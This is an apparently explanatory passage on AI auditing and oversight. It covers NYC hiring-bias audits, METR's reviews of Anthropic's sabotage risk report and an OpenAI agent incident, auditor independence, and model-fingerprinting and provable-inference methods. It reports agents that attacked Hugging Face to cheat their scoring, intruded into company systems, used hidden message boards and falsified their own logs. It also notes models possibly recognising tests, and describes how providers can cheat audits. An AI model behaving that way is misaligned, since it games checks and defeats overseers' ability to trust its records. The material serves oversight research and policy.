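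Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculation leaves such people out. Suppose another 100 people had applied to the hospital without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If they were all women, the ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of worst case to the audits that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

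In the published results, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the individual ratios in an earlier, smaller collection were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because a full audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of full audits would include at least one low ratio. This is a reason not to treat a single low ratio as proof of bias, especially for a small group.

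Some companies nevertheless presented the audits as proof that the tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city did little to correct these problems. In a December 2025 review of the law's first two years, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found almost nothing wrong. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, as Timko and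 Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had published the results properly.

The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The Comptroller's staff made twelve test calls to the city's helpline, and only three went to the right place. In one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer.

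The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations, including stronger reviews of bias audits. But it declined to investigate all 17 cases fully or to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Without such a process, employers that publish nothing still have little reason to worry.

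Most of these weaknesses come from how the city wrote and enforced its law, and a better law could avoid them. It could require auditors to use the employer's own data and real cut-off score, and to send every report to a public archive. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such an archive, along with tests for more kinds of discrimination.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The New York audits apply a fixed formula, whereas METR critiqued Anthropic's argument in detail. Anthropic's report assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that an AI model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or corrupting the training data of its successors. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in February and March 2026 it reviewed a later report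 on Claude Opus 4.6.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had shown METR the full report, including five passages it removed from the public version, and a draft of its internal critique. It had also answered more than two dozen questions.

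METR found some of the reasoning less convincing. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. METR said it was "uncertain" about this claim, partly because the model may have recognised the tests as artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, though none of it was severe.

Anthropic's evidence about what the model could do was another weak point. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom in the end thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

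The review also revealed an honest error. Anthropic told METR privately that its test of how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but made it slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

METR says it was more confident in its conclusion partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Public use is decent evidence about ability, because somebody would probably have noticed a big leap. It is weaker evidence about sabotage within Anthropic, because customers would have little chance of seeing it.

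Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The clearest benefit was probably that readers got a better argument as well as a second opinion. But METR depended heavily on Anthropic's answers, and a company that lied consistently might have got a similar verdict. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though METR reworded only one minor point, to protect confidential information. METR wants future companies to have no such veto.

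### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR had much more raw evidence. OpenAI gave two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning during the July incident. It also gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' unauthorised message board. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

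METR traced the agents' interest in how they were scored to tests that many of them could not pass in the intended way. Those that joined the attack on Hugging Face recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group cheat. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had falsified the evidence. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels deal mainly with deception by companies, but some of these agents had worked on ways to alter the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the records contained false entries that agents had deliberately created. Those METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that agents had successfully altered other records.

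To check whether the evidence was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the agents' records for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This made it unlikely that OpenAI or the agents had hidden a large part of what happened there.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These AI analysts ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often described the behaviour of the agents under investigation too charitably. METR found no case of an analyst lying but wasn't confident that it would have detected one. Using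 a model from another company might have reduced this risk.

OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It asked for an analysis of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

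OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and took out some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR accepted no payment and says it marked every removal that was important to its conclusions. Even so, some readers of the report on LessWrong, an online forum, thought OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to count as independent. Others pointed out that OpenAI had originally allowed two days and then invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. Both return visits led to substantial revisions, which suggests that a report written after the first two days would have been much less reliable.

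These restrictions limit any judgement of OpenAI more than they limit METR's account of what the agents did that week, which rests on a large body of evidence. METR's report can't settle California's allegations of ignored warning signs and poor monitoring, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded most of the earlier events and the effectiveness of the safeguards.

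## Who appoints, pays and supervises auditors

METR took no money for its investigation at OpenAI, but OpenAI still controlled much of it. Payment is only one part of an auditor's independence, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who chooses the auditor and can replace it?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope of the audit?
- Who grants access to the evidence?
- Who decides what the public gets to read?

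Some of the best evidence that it matters who appoints, pays and supervises auditors comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting factories must pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The others each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they visited cut their emissions.

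The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and supervised all at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. AI auditors' work would also be harder to check than a chimney measurement, which a second engineer can repeat. Two competent evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether it could hide harmful goals.

There are at least four ways to organise AI auditing:

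| | Company-hired auditor | Government institute | Licensed private regulator | Private auditor under a public supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The company | The government | The company, from a licensed list | Independent directors of the company, from registered firms |
| Who pays | Usually the company | Taxpayers | The company | The company |
| Who sets the scope | The company and the auditor, by contract | The institute, or an agreement with the company | The private regulator, to meet the government's goals | Mostly the law and the supervisor's standards |
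| Who grants access | The company | The company, unless a law compels it | The company, as a condition of doing business | The company, under a legal duty |
| Who controls publication | Whoever the contract says | The government | The government, through the licence | The law, which prescribes a public report |

### Auditors hired by the company

A company can hire an auditor without waiting for a new law, and it can pick people who understand its models. It may also show them material it would be reluctant to send to a government, such as the draft internal critique that Anthropic shared with METR.

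An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to please it. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for services other than the audit. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the Enron account. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it.

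Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would have perhaps half a dozen clients, so losing one could ruin it. An evaluator funded by donations avoids this pressure, but it can still lose its access if it offends a developer.

Andersen had detailed accounting rules to apply, and investigators could later show where Enron's accounts had broken them. AI auditors have few agreed standards, so a lenient auditor could write a flattering report on a developer's safeguards without breaking any rule. That would make the leniency harder to prove.

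A firm might also help to design a company's safety controls and then audit its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this and about narrow audits that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but both warnings fit what happened at Enron and in New York's bias audits.

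### Government examiners

A government institute doesn't rely on the company it examines for its next contract. It can also draw on classified knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons that private evaluators may not see. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models. But they have done so largely by agreement with the developers, and an institute without legal powers depends on a company's goodwill much as METR does.

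Governments also have interests. In September 2026 President Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and described a race with China that would have no "second place", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An official working for a president with these views may hesitate to delay an American model.

An agency that lacks staff or expertise may delegate oversight work to the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do many certification tasks on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it gave a flight-control program called MCAS more power to push the plane's nose down, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The program relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both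 planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived potential "undue pressure". In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the job of approving the people who do this work and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

The FAA was still in a much stronger position than an AI agency would be. It had decades of detailed rules, and it could ground every 737 MAX in the country once it recognised the danger. AI has no comparable technical rules, and no agency can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

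### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show how it would achieve results set by the government, such as a maximum accident rate. Every AI company covered by the law would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. The government would monitor the results and could withdraw a licence.

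For recruitment software, the government might turn the four-fifths rule into a binding minimum. One licensed regulator might test its clients' tools every month with invented CVs, and another might analyse real hiring records. If one method found more bias at a lower cost, the regulator that developed it could win customers. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better methods than a government department would, and to attract experts whom a department couldn't afford.

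But a company may prefer whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme needs a government able to keep the private regulators honest.

This seems feasible for hiring bias, because enough people apply for jobs to show within months whether a regulator's methods work. It is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator holds the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 1% a year, while a lax one lets it reach 3%. The chance of a clean record after five years is about 95% for the strict regulator (0.99⁵) and about 86% for the lax one (0.97⁵). A government that looked only at results would probably see two clean records. It would have to study the regulators' methods instead,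 which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to save the government from needing.

### Private auditors under a public supervisor

After Enron, Congress kept private auditors but changed who controlled them. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor, and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. A similar system for AI would use existing specialists and expose audit firms to penalties for careless work.

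Supervision hasn't made all financial audits reliable. In 2023, more than twenty years after the reform, the board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had gathered too little evidence for its opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones.

The supervisor may also side with the company. Wirecard, a German payments firm, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in bank accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. For part of that time, according to the Financial Times, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. When journalists reported signs of fraud in 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from taking new bets against Wirecard's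 shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

Doubts about Wirecard finally became hard to ignore in April 2020, when another accounting firm, KPMG, reported that it couldn't confirm whether much of the company's business was real. Wirecard's supervisory board had hired KPMG for a special investigation. Wirecard paid KPMG too, but KPMG had specific allegations to check, and Wirecard published the report. Payment by the audited company is a bad sign, but the scope of an audit and the freedom to report bad news can matter as much.

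EY could have asked the bank, but an AI auditor often has no equivalent outside party to ask, because the logs, test results and weights are on the developer's computers. Computing power is a partial exception. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows roughly how much computing power the developer used, and an auditor could compare this with the training runs the developer has disclosed. The check wouldn't work for Google, which runs its own data centres.

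Rules for auditors can loosen once memories of a scandal fade. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the accounting board, plans to ease audit rules from the Enron period. American accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. The rules may still be worth keeping, but auditors have a financial interest in how much auditing the law requires, and AI auditors would too.

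### The White House accord

American policy relies on auditors hired by AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this and receive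 the reports.

This resembles the structure that American companies use for financial audits, but leaves out some of its most important parts. The accord creates no equivalent of the accounting board. As Desai points out, it also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

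The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan lists three tasks for 31 December: forming the internal team, hiring the external auditor, and announcing a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

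The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. This order is reasonable if they spend January learning how a company works, but the companies could also ask them to help write the standards, which would create the conflict Desai describes. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan reported on 6 December.

OpenAI may try to use the four organisations it chose in November for its embedded assessments to meet its commitments. The September accord seems to allow this, since an "evaluator" is enough under its terms, but the December commitment is to hire an "auditor". Nobody has published a definition that settles whether the four organisations qualify as auditors.

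A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. The government announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

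The promises could still have some legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, a regulator might sue it for deception under existing consumer law. A company that hired a weak auditor and described the audit accurately would face much less legal risk.

### What New York dropped and the EU asks for

As introduced, the bill that became New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to check their compliance and to send yearly reports to the Attorney General. The final law has no such requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

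Lawmakers removed the audits in an amendment before they approved the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul later insisted on replacing much of the bill with text modelled on California's SB 53, but the audits were already gone. The lawmakers' reason is unclear. They also removed protections for whistleblowers, and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that New York's labour law already covered most of that ground. MultiState reports no similar explanation for the audits. The cost and the shortage of qualified auditors are plausible reasons, but this is a guess.

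Hochul's negotiations did remove a ban on releasing any model that its developer judged would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If both provisions had survived, an auditor could have checked whether a company's reasons for releasing a model were honest. Under the final law, the state's new AI office may add reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask developers to disclose any outside reviews they commission, but requiring the reviews would probably take another law.

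Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk and protect confidential information. They must not depend on the developer financially or managerially, and the developer may not control their conclusions.

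A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for suitable evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. This second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly.

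The developer still chooses the evaluators. The Code is stronger than the White House accord on publication. Developers include outside evaluators' reports, where available, in what they send to the EU's AI Office, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within any confidentiality agreement they have signed. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must find another way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act requires it to evaluate a model with systemic risk, but doesn't require it to use outside evaluators.

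### Three bills in Congress

Two weeks before the White House accord, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) urged the Senate to make audits "both mandatory and conducted independently". It also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards. Three proposals now in Congress would at least partly meet these demands, though none is law.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who would examine the models and what would happen after the examination.

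The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released to the public. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for pay or permission, which would remove the main weakness of the White House accord. They would still depend on the government's willingness to hire enough experts and let them report unfavorable findings.

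Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act are closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because they would use independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and has no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers would have less to hold a developer to.

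Trahan introduced an earlier version of her bill in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that this version also proposed audits and transparency reports. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called it a meaningful step but argued that oversight would start too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The records matter because even a fully independent auditor can't reconstruct a decision to release a model if nobody wrote down the reasons.

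Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy. According to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation, so a Democratic majority in Congress might not be enough. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. If Trump signed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028.

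### Who can compel access

A private auditor can see only what a company agrees to show. If the company withholds evidence, the auditor can resign or note the refusal in the report, but only someone with legal authority can force the company to hand the evidence over.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives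 and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

Testimony can reveal what managers knew about a danger and when they knew it, which testing a model cannot. But the FTC enforces consumer and competition law. It has no routine safety inspection programme and no express power to station evaluators inside a developer.

In October, Trump put the agency's chairman and the director of national intelligence in charge of the task force that oversees the White House accord, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The chairman therefore helps to run a voluntary scheme with two companies that his agency is investigating. The companies might take their promises more seriously as a result, or the agency might become less willing to embarrass companies whose cooperation the White House has praised.

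Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand a general-purpose model's documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission can also evaluate the model if this information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. Developers must then provide access through an interface or other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This provision doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover tests that run on them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access.

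The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out such an evaluation. It would choose the experts, set their task and compel the developer to give them access, so they would be far more independent than an auditor hired under the White House accord. But the arrangement is for investigations and doesn't provide regular checks of every important model. Confidentiality rules would also limit how much of the experts' findings the public could read.

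National authorities in the EU will have similar powers over high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, from December 2027. If a high-risk tool's documentation doesn't show whether it has discriminated, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality agency, can ask the national authority to organise a technical test. For the rejected billing clerk, this may be more useful than any audit the software company commissions, because the company would not choose who does the test or what it examines.

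## Tracking systems that change after they are checked

Such a test would show how the screening tool behaves on the day of the test. The software company may have changed the tool since the clerk was rejected, and may change it again a week after the test.

An audit or pre-release test examines one version of a system once, under particular conditions. Monitoring means collecting evidence repeatedly or continuously while people use the system, to notice changes and harm. It might show that the hospital's tool began rejecting more women in March, but not why. An audit in January could have examined the tool in much more depth and still missed this change.

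Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically if one of them fails. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and software would continuously monitor what changes quickly. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift means changes to a deployed system that make an earlier check out of date. Suppose an auditor tests the hospital's tool in January and reports that women and men with equivalent CVs are equally likely to get an interview, and that commands applicants hide in their CVs almost never work. The software company then changes one thing about the tool.

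| What changes | Are women and men still treated alike? | Do hidden commands still fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: the prompt now asks for only the best 10% of applicants | Unknown, since Karvonen and Marks saw bias appear after changes like this | Probably, but worth a quick retest |
| Filter: a cheaper program looks for hidden commands | Probably, unless it also deletes ordinary text from some CVs | Unknown |
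| Tool: the model can now search the web for applicants | Unknown, since it may find photos and family details | Unknown, since web pages can contain commands too |
| Routing: a smaller model takes over at busy times | Only for applications that the original model handles | Only for applications that the original model handles |
| Weights: the AI developer updates its model | Unknown | Unknown |

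Findings about the company, such as who may change the prompt, would still be true after all five changes. But the first finding could become outdated even if the tool stayed the same, for instance if the hospital raised its cut-off score.

AI systems do change without users' knowledge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts three incidents in 2025 when rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok. That same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the bugs. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

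The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The provider that makes a change, such as editing the system's prompt, is also the first to judge whether it meets this definition.

An auditor could reduce this problem by attaching an exact list of the prompt, filter, tools, routing rules, model version and cut-off score to the report. Any difference from the list would trigger an automatic rerun of the audit's tests. Running a few thousand paired CVs overnight is inexpensive, and the auditor would need to return only if the results had changed. This works as long as the company reports its changes honestly. Otherwise, someone has to find out from the outside whether the deployed model is still the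 audited one.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. An auditor therefore has to compare sets of answers instead of single ones.

Suppose the auditor still has access to the version that passed the audit, and sends one borderline CV ten times to that version and ten times to the live tool. The audited version answers "yes" nine times, and the live tool answers "yes" three times. Within each set of ten, 80% of the possible pairs of answers match for the audited version and 53% match for the live tool. Of the pairs with one answer from each set, only 34% match.

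Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn such figures into a distance by adding the first two and subtracting twice the third:

0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65

If the two versions behaved alike, answers would match across the sets about as often as within them, and the distance would be close to zero. To see whether 0.65 could be a coincidence, a computer repeatedly shuffles the 20 answers into two random groups of ten and recalculates the distance. About 2% of shuffles give a distance of at least 0.65. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the tool has changed. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token.

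Gao, Liang and Guestrin first tried the test on open models that they had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise weights to save computing power). With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It could usually also detect light fine-tuning, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts.

In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 services from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the services of Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. Liang disclosed the connection, and the team shared nothing with any provider before publication.

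A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. The provider may have quantized the model to save money, or its engineers may have made a mistake. Passing the test doesn't prove that the provider is honest either, because the test misses many changes.

### Model substitution in practice

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the riskier market of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, without disclosing where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a model chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 matched the wrong model. Two services' "GPT-5" looked most like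 GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

At least one of the eleven mismatches doesn't look like fraud. One service's "GPT-5-mini" matched the larger GPT-5, and a reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered. In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. The test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin missed about 19%.

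The "Gemini 2.5 Flash" offered by all three services matched that model's fingerprint, but it answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. A buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in quality.

An outsider checking a closed model has no published weights to compare it with. The protocol in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) instead uses a reference fingerprint, made up of a trusted copy's one-token answers to a set of questions. The auditor later asks the live service some of the same questions and measures how much its answers have changed. The hospital's auditor could collect such a fingerprint on the last day of the audit.

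Constant monitoring needs cheaper tests, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for "border inputs", unusual prompts for which two words are tied as the model's most likely answer. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. If an unchanged model picks each word half the time, the chance that ten answers are all the same is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. With only three answers, the chance is 25%, so the method combines several prompts.

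The researchers monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had begun to redirect requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.52 a year. In a separate search, however, the researchers found border inputs for only 78% of the services they tried.

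*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method from the same group that can detect a single step of fine-tuning. The method only works if a company provides the probabilities its model assigns to the tokens in its answers, and many companies don't.

Tests this sensitive will also react to harmless software updates. An alarm is a good reason to repeat the bias tests, but it isn't evidence that the tool has become unfair.

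### Showing auditors a better-behaved system

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads.

An AI company could do something similar. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises well-known test questions, sends them to the genuine model and sends all other questions to a cheaper one. The provider could also watch for the auditor's account, or for the same prompt arriving ten times in a row. If it recognised every test, asking more questions wouldn't expose the switch.

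A company may pass an audit and then behave differently. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues assumed that a company can switch after the audit to any model that agrees with the answers it has already given. They proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling for estimating something like the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. Large language models are extremely flexible, so auditors can't rely on clever questions to prevent this kind of cheating, though the proof doesn't make audits pointless.

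A provider can also cheat on only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model into those of the original. When 20% came from the quantized model, the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. Collecting more answers would help, because a small difference remains, but an auditor needs roughly 25 times as many to detect a difference one-fifth the size equally clearly.

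The best defence is to make tests indistinguishable from normal use. With the hospital's help, a regulator could mix invented CVs in with real applications. It could also pick real applications at random after the tool had decided on them, and run the same CVs through the audited version. The software company couldn't have treated those applications differently, because nobody had chosen them yet.

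*DiFR* (2025) makes such replays much more precise. A number called a seed determines a model's random choices, so the same model with the same seed should produce almost the same text. The method needed only 300 tokens to detect a heavily quantized model almost without error. The examiner needs both the weights and the seed, would usually have to work on the developer's computers, and has to trust the company's records of which answers it gave.

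### Tying an answer to a particular model

Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the need for this trust.

The simplest tool is a commitment, made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single weight in the model gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. At the end of the audit, the developer computes the hash of the weights in front of the auditor and publishes it. If the developer later shows an inspector a different file, the hashes won't match. The software company can commit to its prompt in the same way, after adding a long random number so that competitors can't find the prompt by hashing likely guesses. A commitment stops a company from later changing its account of what it promised to run, but it doesn't show which file the server used to answer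 a request.

A cryptographic proof can fill this gap:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. It rewrites the model's calculations in whole numbers, because chips round decimals in slightly different ways from run to run.
3. For each answer, the server records the intermediate results and expresses the whole calculation as equations that connect them.
4. A program condenses the equations into a proof. Checking the proof involves random combinations of the equations, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail.
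5. In a zero-knowledge proof, the program also masks the numbers, so the person who checks it learns that the calculation was correct but nothing else about the weights.

This was far too slow for large models until two systems published in November 2026 made it much more practical. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system the company built with outside cryptographers. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents an open-source system that is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, a leading system from 2024.

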